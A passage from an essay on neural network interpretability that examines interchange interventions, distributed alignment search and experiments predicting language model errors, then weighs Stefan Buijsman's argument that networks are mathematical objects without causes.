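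$$L_1=z,\qquad L_2=x+y,\qquad L_3=x+y,\qquad \text{output}=1\cdot L_1+0\cdot L_2+1\cdot L_3.$$

A probe recovers *x* + *y* perfectly from both *L*₂ and *L*₃, but an interchange intervention shows that *L*₃ affects the output and *L*₂ does not. In an introduction to the method, the Stanford AI Lab runs the network on (1, 3, 5) and then on (4, 5, 6). Giving *L*₃ its value from the second run changes the first run's output from 9 to 14, as the hypothesis predicts. Doing the same to *L*₂ leaves the output at 9, because its weight is zero.

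A linear probe would also recover *x* + *y* from the input layer, before the network has added anything, because the probe can add the two numbers itself. High probe accuracy can therefore reflect the probe's own computation. Interventions have a related weakness. Replacing the inputs *x* and *y* with 4 and 5 also gives 14, whatever order the network adds in, so a successful exchange at an early stage does not show that the network has computed *x* + *y* by then.

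Probes are still useful in the search. A large network has a huge number of places to test, and the Stanford researchers have used probes to pick out likely ones. They also use attribution methods, which estimate how much each unit contributes to the output and could rule out *L*₂ before anyone runs an exchange.

### Word relations in BERT

The same 2021 paper applied interchange interventions to BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and judges whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences came from the Multiply Quantified Natural Language Inference (MQNLI) corpus and combine quantifiers such as "every" and "some" with negation and modifiers.

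The high-level model was a tree that compares corresponding words first, then phrases, then whole sentences. For example, "tall baker" is narrower than "baker", so "some tall baker sells bread" implies "some baker sells bread". Replacing "some" with "no" reverses the implication. If a network follows the tree, some part of it should hold the relation between the two noun phrases, and copying that part's contents from one run into another should change the final judgement as the tree predicts.

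Geiger and colleagues found that BERT realised parts of the tree, but they found none of this structure in a simpler baseline network. The positive finding is the stronger of the two because, as they acknowledge, experimenters can miss a structure by testing the wrong places. The baseline may therefore have had some structure that they did not find.

### How distributed alignment search works

A small example shows why exchanging whole neurons can fail where exchanging rotated coordinates succeeds. Suppose a network for the same-different task stores two facts in two neurons. Let *p* be 1 if the first pair of objects differs and 0 if it matches, and let *q* be the same for the second pair. The right answer is yes when *p* and *q* are equal. The neurons hold

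$$n_1=p+q,\qquad n_2=p-q.$$

On a base input with *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, the neurons are (1, 1) and the answer is no. On a source input with *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, they are (1, −1) and the answer is also no. Taking *p* alone from the source should give *p* = 0 and *q* = 0 and change the answer to yes. But no exchange of neurons isolates *p*. Copying *n*₁ from the source changes nothing, since it is 1 in both runs, and copying *n*₂ turns the whole state into the source state, so the answer remains no in both cases.

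The two neurons are axes of a plane, which we can also describe with axes turned by 45 degrees. One new axis measures *n*₁ + *n*₂, which depends only on *p*, and the other measures *n*₁ − *n*₂, which depends only on *q*. If we turn the axes, copy the first coordinate from the source and turn back, the neurons become (0, 0), which stands for *p* = 0 and *q* = 0, and the answer is now yes.

Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, write the exchange as

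$$r_{\text{new}}=(I-Q^{\top}Q)\,r_{\text{base}}+Q^{\top}Q\,r_{\text{source}},$$

where *r* is the list of activations at the chosen place and the rows of *Q* are perpendicular directions of length one. The second term takes from the source run whatever lies along those directions, and the first keeps everything else from the base run. In the example, *Q* is the single row (1, 1)/√2.

The search begins with a guess for *Q* and a large set of input pairs. For each pair, the researchers use the high-level model to work out what the answer should be after the exchange. They then make the exchange in the network, compare its output with that answer, and use the error to adjust *Q* slightly, while the network's weights stay frozen. After many pairs, they test the directions on new pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy. They need new pairs because the search adjusts *Q* to fit the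 hypothesis, so a high score on the training pairs alone would be weak evidence. The restriction to rotations also matters, because a flexible enough map can match a network to almost any algorithm.

Geiger, Wu and their colleagues, who invented the method, tried it on a network trained on the same-different task and reported structure that earlier searches over whole neurons had missed. In 2023, Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a much larger language model with 7 billion weights, using prompts that asked whether an item's price fell within a given range. They also had the search learn how many directions to use for each variable, which had previously been set by hand.

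Their favoured hypothesis had two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the price exceeds the lower bound and one for whether it is below the upper bound. An algorithm that measured the distance from the middle of the range would give the same answers on every prompt, so the model's answers alone could not distinguish the two. Replacing the value of one check with its value from another prompt can distinguish them. Suppose the base prompt has a price of 5 and a range from 2 to 8, and the source prompt has a price of 9 and a range from 3 to 7. Taking the upper check from the source should change the answer from yes to no, while taking the lower check should leave it at yes. Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca used the two checks, and found that the alignment held when the inputs and instructions changed.

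An accuracy figure from such an experiment needs a baseline. In the same-different task, exchanging *p* at random leaves the right answer unchanged half the time, so a unit with no effect on the output scores 50 per cent. If a hypothesis predicts that nine exchanges in ten will leave the answer unchanged, such a unit scores 90 per cent. Interchange intervention accuracy also differs from accuracy on the task. The Stanford researchers report networks that answered every test question correctly but fell short on interchange intervention accuracy, because they solved the task in a different way from the one the high-level model describes.

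### Predicting a language model's mistakes

The argument so far has been that interventions reveal which information a network uses. Huang and colleagues looked for a practical consequence. If some internal features produce a language model's correct answers, those features should also help predict when it will answer incorrectly, even on prompts unlike those the researchers have studied. Features that merely accompany correct answers should become less reliable predictors when the prompts change.

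They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, and chose five tasks for which earlier research had already proposed a high-level model.

| Task | What the model has to do | Variable located inside it | Changes to the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Give the name that appears only once in a sentence | Whether that name comes first or second | Chinese names; a reworded question |
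| PriceTag | Judge whether a price is within a range | The lower and upper checks | Another currency; typing errors |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | The country | A Japanese template; example cities from one country |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | The position of the right option | Options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on; a misleading fifth option |
| UnlearnHP | Obey an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter | Whether to refuse | Longer passages; a reworded question |

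The changes don't alter the task, so a systematic solution should still work. But they reduced the model's accuracy, from 98 to 71 per cent for the reworded IOI question and from 97 to 96 per cent for the longer Harry Potter passages. Huang and colleagues chose changes that caused errors because they needed errors to predict.

They compared several ways to predict whether a model's answer is correct. A confidence score uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of its answer. A correctness probe is trained on labelled examples to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations. It can read these at the last word of the prompt, which is common, or at the variable that distributed alignment search located. Value probing also reads that variable, but is trained only to recognise its possible values, such as "first" and "second". It predicts a mistake if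 the activations don't clearly fit any value.

Counterfactual simulation is the only predictor that intervenes on each new prompt. For example, a prompt might say that Anna and Tom are at a station and Tom gives a book to someone. The answer is Anna, the first of the two names. The researchers take the activations that should carry "first" and insert them into runs on other prompts, which the model is known to handle correctly. In a sentence about Maria and Paul, the model should now answer Maria, whichever name was right before. The score is the share of such sentences in which the model gives the expected answer. If the score is high, the model's answer to the original prompt is probably right.

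Each predictor was tested on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Its score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On familiar prompts, using interventions to locate a variable helped little. A probe scored the same at the last word as at the located variable on PriceTag (0.955), RAVEL (0.895), MMLU (0.804) and UnlearnHP (0.940). The location mattered only on IOI, where the probe scored 0.822 at the last word and 0.914 at the variable.

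The results are different after the changes. For each condition, the table shows the two probes and the best of four confidence scores, chosen after seeing the results.

| Changed condition | Best confidence score | Probe at the last word | Probe at the located variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| PriceTag, typing errors | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
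| IOI, reworded | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| RAVEL, Japanese template | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| RAVEL, examples from one country | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| MMLU, new labels | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| MMLU, misleading option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| UnlearnHP, longer passage | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The two probe columns give the cleanest comparison in the study because the probes differ only in where they read. In the first six rows, the probe at the located variable scores about 0.11 higher on average. On PriceTag and RAVEL, the two probes had been level on familiar prompts, so a researcher could not have used those scores to choose between them. The interchange experiments had already given a reason to prefer the probe at the located variable.

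The advantage disappears in the last four rows because, for MMLU and UnlearnHP, the search located the variable at the last word of the prompt, so both probes read from the same position. The result on the reworded IOI question goes against the general pattern, with a probe on activations outside the located variable scoring 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the probe on the variable itself.

Counterfactual simulation did better than either probe in most conditions, scoring 0.997 on IOI with Chinese names, 0.856 on PriceTag with another currency and 0.810 on MMLU with the misleading option. Huang and colleagues report that it was the best predictor in eight of the ten conditions and raised the average score by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. On IOI, the experimenter may infer the expected position either from the model's answer or from the prompt. Anyone who infers it from the prompt already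 knows the right answer, so in that case the near-perfect score is better evidence that the position variable accounts for the model's errors than that the method could predict them in ordinary use.

In a further experiment, the advantage of counterfactual simulation over confidence scores grew as the task got harder. The prompt gave two example cities from one country and then asked about a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89 per cent of the time, and counterfactual simulation and the best confidence score both reached 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72 per cent and the best confidence score fell to 0.74, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

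Counterfactual simulation has the smallest advantage where researchers know least about the mechanism. MMLU questions range from abstract algebra to international law, and the high-level model covers only their shared multiple-choice format. Confidence scored higher than counterfactual simulation on familiar MMLU questions (0.810 against 0.785), and by a wider margin on longer Harry Potter passages (0.931 against 0.860). Even on PriceTag the high-level model may not be quite right, since Llama seemed to answer no as soon as the lower check failed, without running the upper one.

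Huang and colleagues chose where to read partly through interventions and partly by how well candidate layers predicted correctness on familiar prompts. They also found places in early layers where exchanges succeeded but the activations predicted correctness poorly. They suggest that the model computes these early features easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Places with higher interchange intervention accuracy were better predictors up to a point, but the relationship disappeared as that accuracy approached 100 per cent.

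Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, trained small transformers to judge whether brackets were balanced, using examples that left the rule ambiguous. They could predict the networks' behavior on unfamiliar examples without interventions, by observing attention patterns, which record how strongly a network draws on each part of its input. They present this as a challenge to the idea that only interventions can support an explanation.

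The result refutes the claim that prediction always requires interventions. Value probing and correctness probing do not intervene on the new prompt, and reading is often enough once an experiment has established where to look. But information that predicts an output does not necessarily explain it. In the addition network, *L*₂ is useful for predicting the output because it holds two thirds of the numbers being added, but it plays no part in producing that output. An attention pattern could likewise help predict an output without helping to produce it.

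### Separating the inputs where an interpretation works

A hypothesis can do well on average and still fail on some inputs. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, divide the inputs into those that a hypothesis explains well and those it doesn't. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that they don't mistake an error by the network for a fault in the interpretation. They then make the exchange between pairs of inputs in both directions, and join two inputs with a line if the network gives the predicted output both times.

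In a perfectly interpreted group, every input is joined to every other. Because a few failed exchanges would break up an otherwise coherent group, Li and colleagues accept groups in which at least 98 per cent of the pairs are joined. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. Without this step, one could defend almost any hypothesis by discarding the inputs on which it fails.

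Their worked example is GPT-2-small, a small language model they trained to evaluate the formula "(*a* and *b*) or *c*". Each letter stands for a simple comparison that is true half the time. The model reached 99.7 per cent accuracy, but it could have done so by working out "(*a* or *c*) and (*b* or *c*)" instead, which is true in exactly the same cases.

Li and colleagues started with a deliberately crude hypothesis containing only the final answer. Distributed alignment search found a place midway through the computation where exchanging the answer worked about 78 per cent of the time. When they sorted the inputs, the well-interpreted group consisted mostly of cases where "*a* and *b*" was false. In those cases the final answer equals *c*, so a place that carries only *c* appears to carry the answer.

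A rough calculation gives almost the same figure. Suppose the place carries *c* and nothing else. If *c* is true in the source, the network and the hypothesis agree that the answer is true. If *c* is false, they agree only when "*a* and *b*" has the same value in both inputs, which happens in ten cases out of sixteen. The expected accuracy is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{10}{16}\approx 0.81.$$

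The calculation also gives perfect agreement within each group and only 50 per cent between them. Li and colleagues also found high accuracy within both groups and low accuracy between them. But the second group's score means little, because when "*a* and *b*" is true, the answer is true whatever *c* is, so exchanging one answer for another cannot produce an error.

Li and colleagues used the division to identify the missing variable. They added "*a* and *b*" to the high-level model, and the search found a place elsewhere in the network that matched it almost perfectly. An earlier place matched it only partly, and by sorting the inputs again they identified *a* as the next missing variable. By repeating the procedure, they recovered the first version of the formula from scratch.

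A probe would have been less helpful at the start. If the place carries only *c*, a probe trained to read the final answer there would be right seven times out of eight. Its errors would also fall where "*a* and *b*" is true, so a careful researcher might have noticed the same missing distinction. But the probe could not have shown that the network goes on to use *c* from that place.

### Which claims need an intervention

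Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many interpretability papers make stronger kinds of claims than their evidence supports. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between three kinds of statements, which are, from weakest to strongest, about correlation, about the effects of a change, and about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence for a weaker kind of statement does not by itself support a stronger one.

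Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations, researchers can claim that the layer contains this information, but not that it computes refusal, because an earlier layer could be influencing both the activations and the refusal. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers can claim that the overwriting has this effect on the prompts they tested. They still can't claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that it will operate against new ways around the model's safeguards. The third kind of claim is about which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it complied with.

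Joshi and colleagues consider claims of this last kind largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a network whose output is fixed by its input. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without a change to the activations, whereas a doctor cannot observe the same patient both with and without a drug on the same morning. Testing a proposed change takes one more run. Finding the change is harder, and so is knowing what the altered activations represent, especially if no ordinary prompt would produce them.

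Their warning about the second kind of claim applies directly to causal abstraction. High interchange intervention accuracy supports a hypothesis for a particular map, set of exchanges and range of inputs, but other hypotheses may fit the same results. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the evidence identifies a class of explanations that the experiments cannot distinguish. Li and colleagues narrow that class by dividing the inputs, and Huang and colleagues narrow it by using changed prompts, but neither approach reduces it to a single explanation.

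Joshi and colleagues also say that calling a circuit the mediator of some behaviour is a claim about causal influence. Their own definition of an intervention requires less, since it is the formal definition applied to a layer's activations.

The addition network shows that the contrast with correlation does little to settle whether these explanations presuppose causal principles. *L*₂ correlates with the output because of the particular inputs we feed in, while the output's dependence on *L*₃ is a property of the formula. Anyone who can read the formula can see without an experiment that *L*₂ has a weight of zero. Researchers intervene on Llama because its formula is far too long to read this way. From the experiment, they learn how a later value varies with an intermediate one, which they would also learn from the formula if they could read it.

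An interventionist can reply that Huang and colleagues found more than dependence. Some of the relations they located held when the language, currency or wording changed, and interventionists regard such stability as a mark of a good causal explanation. But the network uses the same weights for prices in pounds as for prices in dollars, so a mathematician would also expect the function to stay fixed. The experiments show in addition that the located variable still summarises the function well when the inputs change. It remains open whether to call that variable a cause of the answer.

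## The network as a mathematical object: Buijsman's non-causal reading

Stefan Buijsman, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, would not call such a variable a cause, because he thinks a neural network is the wrong kind of thing to contain causes. In 2022 he published an account of explanations in machine learning that relied on Woodward's interventionism and Halpern and Pearl's causal models. He and several colleagues also built an explanation tool based on it. In his 2026 chapter, he keeps most of the method but no longer claims that it finds causes.

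### A function and a piece of software

One of Buijsman's two arguments starts from the way textbooks introduce machine learning, as a search for the function that best maps example inputs to their outputs. Mathematicians have also proved that several classes of neural network can approximate a very wide range of functions. Buijsman concludes that a machine learning system is primarily mathematical, and that people who want it explained want to understand the function. Some explanation methods already work on the function directly. For example, to find which pixels matter in an image's classification, researchers can calculate how steeply the function changes with respect to each pixel.

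This argument is not enough on its own. Astronomers describe a planet's position as a function of time, even though gravity acts on the planet. The function a network computes also leaves out the algorithm's intermediate steps, which causal abstraction needs to distinguish the three-gate circuit from its rearranged alternative.

Buijsman bases his argument on the nature of software. A program can run on thousands of machines and survives its deletion from any one of them, so it is hard to identify it with a piece of hardware. In 1999 Timothy Colburn called software a "concrete abstraction", something abstract that always refers to hardware that could run it. Buijsman finds it hard to see how one thing could be both abstract and concrete. He prefers a later view on which software is an abstract artifact, a specification that people create for a purpose and that machines carry out more or less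 correctly. The algorithm, the programming language and the machine code lie between the programmer's intention and the electrical charges in the chip. On this view, causal processes take place in the chip, and the network is a specification that the chip follows.

The case for separating the network from the computer that runs it is clearest when the computer malfunctions. Suppose a computer is running the hand-built network on 1, 1, 0, 1 when a stray particle flips a memory cell, so that *H*₁ becomes 1 instead of 0. The computer prints "yes". The network's output for that input is still "no", just as 2 + 2 is still 4 when a calculator is broken. To explain the printed answer, we have to mention the particle, which is not part of the network's specification. The computer's output matches the network's only if the code has no bugs and the hardware works, and Buijsman takes this condition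 to show that the computer and the network are different things.

The particle has the same physical effect as the interchange intervention described earlier, which also set *H*₁ to 1 on this input and changed the answer to yes. If the network is an abstract object, the experimenter has not changed it but has made the computer run a second network, in which a constant replaces the formula for *H*₁, and compared the two.

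Trained networks fit this account of software less well. A programmer writes the instructions for multiplying activations by weights and can get them wrong, so those instructions have a standard of correctness. But nobody specified that Alpaca should check a price against two bounds separately. Training produced that procedure, so we can't appeal to a programmer's intention to decide whether a departure from it is an error. The weights may still be an abstract object, since anyone can copy them from one machine to another. But the algorithm that causal abstraction looks for is a pattern in those weights that researchers have to discover.

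### Dependence without causes

Buijsman replaces causation with counterfactual dependence, which takes several forms in machine learning. A network's output depends on its input and internal values, and the function it computes depends on its training data. For instance, face-recognition systems used to be much less accurate for people with darker skin. Researchers traced the gap to training sets of mostly light-skinned faces, and more representative data reduced it. The training data explain the gap because the system would have computed a different function if the data had been different.

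Buijsman can keep the tools of Geiger and colleagues because those tools track this kind of dependence, whether or not it is causal. When researchers run an altered network on a computer, they learn what the dependence is from the physical process, much as we learn the product of two large numbers from a calculator. He is also sympathetic to philosophers who allow talk of interventions where there are no causes.

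Other theories of explanation could be adapted too. A mechanistic account could use operations on inputs and hidden layers instead of physical activities, though Buijsman thinks it would then differ little from the interventionist account. A unificationist account explains many facts by bringing them under one pattern of argument. It suits mathematics because it could group a network's inputs and outputs without relying on claims about what would happen if something changed, but it would give interchange experiments no special role.

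### Woodward's conditions on a hidden activation

To see whether changes to a network qualify as interventions, Buijsman removes the word "cause" from Woodward's four conditions and asks how much is left. He mainly considers changes to the input and the training data, and mentions internal changes only briefly. But causal abstraction relies on an internal change, replacing hidden activations, so that is the case to test. In the earlier example, the experimenter runs the hand-built network on 1, 1, 0, 1 and writes 1 and 0 into *H*₁ and *H*₂.

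One condition is that the intervention causes the variable to take its value. On a computer, the experimenter does this by writing to memory, which can fail if, for example, the code alters a copy of the activations instead of the originals. Buijsman says the condition holds for the abstract network because we are considering an alternative in which the variable has changed. This makes the condition true by stipulation, so it cannot fail as it can on a computer.

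*It overrides the variable's other causes.* Replacing a unit's function with a constant clearly does this. Distributed alignment search is a harder case because it replaces only the part of the activations that lies along certain directions. In the earlier two-neuron example, the neurons hold *p* + *q* and *p* − *q*. After *p* is exchanged, both neurons still depend on *q* from the original run, so the condition fails for each neuron but holds for the rotated coordinate, which depends only on *p*. So whether the exchange is an intervention in Woodward's sense depends on whether we count the neurons or the rotated coordinate as variables.

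*It affects the outcome only through that variable.* Buijsman considers this guaranteed, since a change to the input can affect the output only through the network's function. The same is true of a single hidden unit, because later units receive the new value only from that unit. But it is not guaranteed for high-level variables. In the two-neuron example, copying the second neuron changes *p* from 1 to 0 but also changes *q* from 0 to 1. It fails as an attempt to change *p* alone because it also affects the answer through *q*. Researchers have to find an exchange without this side effect, whether or not they believe that the network contains causes.

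*It is statistically independent of anything that affects the outcome by another route.* This does not apply to a single run with fixed numbers, but it matters when an experimenter makes many runs. Suppose she always writes "different" for the first pair when the second pair differs, and "same" when it matches. The network then answers yes every time, and she could wrongly conclude from her records that the first pair makes no difference. She can avoid the mistake by choosing the values at random, or by comparing each altered run with an unaltered run on the same input.

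### Deciding which changes are interventions

An intervention is a change to a model, so someone has to decide which real-world actions count as which interventions. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a dialogue. Omar has data on two quantities, *A* and *B*, which fit equally well whether *A* causes *B* or *B* causes *A*. Sofia is sure that *A* causes *B*. She asks him to set *B* to 5 and predicts that *A* will keep varying around 0. Omar does something that makes *B* equal to 5, but *A* is now always 1. Sofia objects that he must have changed *A* as well. He tries something else, *A* keeps its old distribution, and Sofia says the experiment has proved her right.

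Sofia's prediction comes true whichever quantity causes the other, because she accepts that Omar has set *B* only if *A* stays the same. If *B* caused *A*, setting *B* to 5 would have changed the average of *A* to 2.5, and Sofia would have taken this as evidence that Omar had intervened on the wrong thing.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove a general result about such disputes. They list four desirable properties of a rule for matching actions to interventions, and show that every rule with all four is circular in the same way as Sofia's. Under a circular rule, any model that fits the data collected without intervening will also pass every experiment. They also develop five rules that avoid the circle, and suggest that scientists often avoid it in practice because protocols and background knowledge restrict which actions count. Their proofs concern probabilistic models, but they think the same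 considerations apply to structural causal models.

For individual units in a neural network, the program supplies a non-circular rule for what counts as an intervention. Writing to the place that holds *H*₁ is an intervention on *H*₁, whatever the output. Circularity is a greater risk for high-level variables. Distributed alignment search chooses its directions to fit a hypothesis, which is something like what Sofia did. Only testing the hypothesis on new pairs of inputs, where it can fail, avoids the circularity.

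Buijsman's condition that there be no bugs or malfunctions carries a similar risk. Whenever a computer's output conflicts with the specification, he can say that the computer malfunctioned, so no run could refute a claim about the abstract network. This is appropriate in mathematics, where a calculator that displays 5 for 2 + 2 needs repair. But researchers use runs as evidence about networks whose outputs they do not know in advance, so they need an independent way to detect a malfunction, such as repeating the run on another machine or checking part of the arithmetic by hand.

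### If a calculation had come out otherwise

Counterfactuals about mathematics are strange because mathematical truths could not have been false. Lewis's theory considers only possible worlds, and 2 + 2 is not 5 in any of them, so on his theory every conditional that begins "if 2 + 2 were 5" is true, however it continues. We therefore cannot use these conditionals to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

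Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017), in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, use structural equations to model how impossible changes to mathematics would change physical facts. In *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics* (2020), they extend the approach to explanations of one mathematical fact by another. They allow impossible worlds as well as possible ones. "If *A* were true, *B* would be true" holds if some world where *A* and *B* are both true is closer to ours than any world where *A* is true and *B* is false. Closer worlds are more similar to ours, so a world where one sum has a different answer may be closer than one where all of arithmetic fails.

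*Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation* raises an objection to this approach. If we change one fact about a number, we change the structure the numbers form, so the counterfactual is no longer about the natural numbers.

Buijsman adopts the account of Baron and colleagues, but the hand-built network shows that applying it requires care. On the input 1, 1, 0, 0 both pairs match, and the network answers yes. The activation of *H*₁ is ReLU(1 − 1), which is ReLU(0), or 0. For *H*₁ to have been 1, it seems that ReLU(0) would have to be 1. But the network applies the ReLU to 0 in several places. If ReLU(0) were 1 everywhere, all four units in the first hidden layer would be 1 and the rest of the calculation would be

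$$\begin{aligned}
K_1=K_2&=\mathrm{ReLU}(0)=1,\qquad K_3=K_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(2)=2,\\
Y&=\mathrm{ReLU}(1+1-1.98-1.98)=0,
\end{aligned}$$

which still means yes. An experimenter who sets *H*₁ alone to 1 gets 0.01, which means no. For the semantics to agree with the experiment, the closest impossible world has to be one where ReLU(0) is 1 at *H*₁ and 0 everywhere else. Similarity could favour that world, since it departs from real arithmetic only once, but someone has to decide that departures are to be counted in this way.

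The counterfactual is easier to understand as a comparison between two ordinary functions, the network as written and the network with *H*₁ fixed at 1. We can compare their outputs without supposing anything impossible. A counterfactual about a different input is easier still, since it only requires evaluating the same function at another input. The formal definition of an intervention already works this way. Strictly speaking, fixing *H*₁ gives us a second network, whereas an engineer who alters a machine has the same machine before and after. This is a weaker form of the complaint about the natural numbers. It seems to matter little for explaining behaviour, because researchers want to know what difference the formula for *H*₁ makes, and they can learn this by comparing the two networks.

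### Equations run both ways

Buijsman considers the direction of explanation the main worry for his account. We explain a network's output by its input and never the reverse, but an equation has no direction. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network that adds three numbers returns 6. If the first number had been 4, the output would have been 9. If the output had been 9 with the other two inputs unchanged, the first number would have been 4. Both statements are true, but only the first helps to explain the output.

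Philosophers who extend the interventionist account beyond causes generally face this difficulty. Jäntgen points out in *Facing asymmetry* that explanation usually runs in only one direction, while counterfactual dependence sometimes runs in both. In machine learning, for example, one can often work out from a trained model what was in its training data, but we wouldn't say that the model explains the data.

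One response, defended by Baron and colleagues and by Lina Jansson and Juha Saatsi, is that backward counterfactuals have no definite answer. The inputs determine the output, but not vice versa. An output of 9 might have come from 4, 2 and 3, from 1, 5 and 3, or from many other inputs. Likewise, eight of the sixteen possible inputs to the hand-built network produce the answer yes.

This response fails wherever a step loses no information. In the two-neuron example, *p* and *q* determine the activations, but the activations also determine *p* and *q*: half the sum of the two activations is *p*, and half their difference is *q*. A full rotation of a layer's activations is always reversible too. If direction came only from indeterminacy, no explanation could have a direction across such a step.

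In *Asymmetries as a Challenge to Counterfactual Accounts of Non-Causal Explanation* (2019), Lange argues that several recent accounts of this kind fail, and that something besides counterfactual dependence must determine the direction of explanation. Buijsman reports two of his examples. In the first, someone breaks a window by throwing a rock. If the window had not broken, the rock would probably not have been thrown, since that is a smaller change than the glass being bulletproof. The dependence holds both ways, but only the rock explains the break. The second example is the mother with 23 strawberries. If we know that her three children got seven each and two were left over, we can work out how many she had. With enough detail added, the backward counterfactual has a definite answer.

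Buijsman agrees, and finds further support in algorithmic recourse, a set of methods for showing people what change to their data would have changed a decision about them. These methods search for the smallest change to an input that produces the desired output, and they return a single answer if the measure of distance is precise enough. In the hand-built network, changing any one input reverses the output, so there are four equally small changes. If we decide that *X*₄ is the easiest to change, only that change remains.

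### Does the order of execution bring causes back?

Buijsman's solution relies on the order in which a program executes its instructions, a feature most mathematical objects lack. The program needs the input before it can calculate the first layer, and the first layer before the second. Overwriting the output at the end leaves the input unchanged. He proposes that explanations follow the order of execution.

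Order in time cannot be enough for explanation, since a computer may calculate *H*₁ before *H*₃ even though *H*₁ does not explain *H*₃. The explanation depends on the computer using one value to determine another, as Buijsman also says. The question is whether this relation belongs to the hardware or to the program.

If the asymmetry belongs to the hardware, it is causal, because one state of the memory brings about the next and changing a late state cannot alter an earlier one. At one point Buijsman seems content with this, suggesting that we can rely on causal asymmetry in the implementations "and be done with it". But then explanations of networks get their direction from causes, even if networks contain none. A critic could fairly say that these explanations still presuppose causation, even though it is no longer part of their content.

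If the relation belongs to the program, it doesn't need causes. The formulas supply its direction, as they do in the structural causal model, even for a network on paper that nobody ever runs. To set the output of the addition network to 9, we replace the output's function and leave the inputs at 1, 2 and 3, so the backward counterfactual is false in the model. Buijsman bases his conclusion first on the direction of the instructions and mentions the hardware as further support. His account stays free of causes only if the relation belongs to the program.

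This version is difficult to defend because a program's direction depends on how someone wrote it. Using the same equations, one program can calculate the two neurons from *p* and *q*, and another can calculate *p* and *q* from the neurons. A recourse tool starts from the decision an applicant wants and works back to an input, so its instructions run in the opposite direction to those of the lending network, yet we do not conclude that the loan decision explains the applicant's income. Buijsman can reply that we are explaining the lending network and should therefore follow its instructions. This seems right, but it leaves open why the order in which a programmer arranged the steps should determine what explains what.

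Buijsman considers one other source of direction, the idea that complex facts rest on simpler ones, which some philosophers use to explain the direction of mathematical proofs. It does not suit machine learning, because a network's output need not be more complex than its input. For example, a network may use thousands of pixels to answer the simple question of whether a patient has a disease. Buijsman concludes, as Lange does, that different explanations may get their direction from different sources. He admits that the order of execution does not help with explanations by constraint, which concern what no system of a certain kind could do. Wayne (2021), in *Explanatory asymmetry in non-causal explanation*, instead looks for the source of direction in the theoretical context in which someone offers an explanation.

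### The running machine and the field's own definition

Many researchers would object that a running network is a physical process. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, treats neurons, layers and circuits as parts of a mechanism, to be studied as biologists study an organism. Researchers divide the system into parts, find out what each does, and work out how they produce the behaviour together. One of his examples is an OpenAI study of units that detect curves in an image-recognition network. The researchers traced how units that detect simple lines feed into the curve detectors, and set out to rebuild the detectors from scratch in a new network.

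Rabiza acknowledges that it may be unclear how parts of a network can be parts of a mechanism. He assumes that neurons are mathematical abstractions of hardware components. This is plausible for a single activation, which the machine usually stores briefly, but less plausible for a neuron as a lasting component, since a network's nodes need not correspond to separate pieces of hardware. Rebuilding the curve detectors does not support the physical reading either, because the project would succeed on any hardware if the new network followed the same algorithm.

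Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make causation part of the field's definition. They count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it is falsifiable, concerns the model itself rather than the larger system around it, refers to real physical entities, and traces a continuous causal chain from input to output. This excludes explanations that only report correlations or state what a component is for. But they also write that neural networks "are mathematical objects", abstract and not physical. Taken literally, this conflicts with the requirement that explanations refer to physical entities, because an abstract object contains none.

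Buijsman could accept their definition of a faithful explanation as a condition on explaining a calculation. Under this definition, an explanation is faithful if the intermediate values it gives at each layer closely match the network's activations there. This requires a step-by-step account with no gaps, but it makes no reference to hardware. In any case, a definition of what researchers in a field are looking for cannot show that the objects they study have causes.

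There is a similar disagreement about computational explanation in cognitive science. Anna-Mari Rusanen and Otto Lappi argue that such explanations describe formal dependencies, not causal ones. They are partly responding to Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver, who regard functional explanations in psychology as incomplete sketches of mechanisms. Piccinini agrees with Buijsman that the same computation can take place in different physical media, but he still counts computational explanation as mechanistic. Rusanen and Lappi are closer to Buijsman, though their argument mainly concerns what a system computes and why, while causal abstraction concerns the steps by which the system computes it.

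### Abstract explanations of concrete events

An explanation can be very abstract and still be causal. Reutlinger and Andersen, in *Abstract versus Causal Explanations?*, point out that "regular smoking is a cause of lung cancer" leaves out almost everything that happens in the cells. They find that the main theories of causation, including those based on counterfactuals, mechanisms and physical processes, all allow causal claims at this level. Leaving out most of the network therefore doesn't make a high-level model with three gates non-causal.

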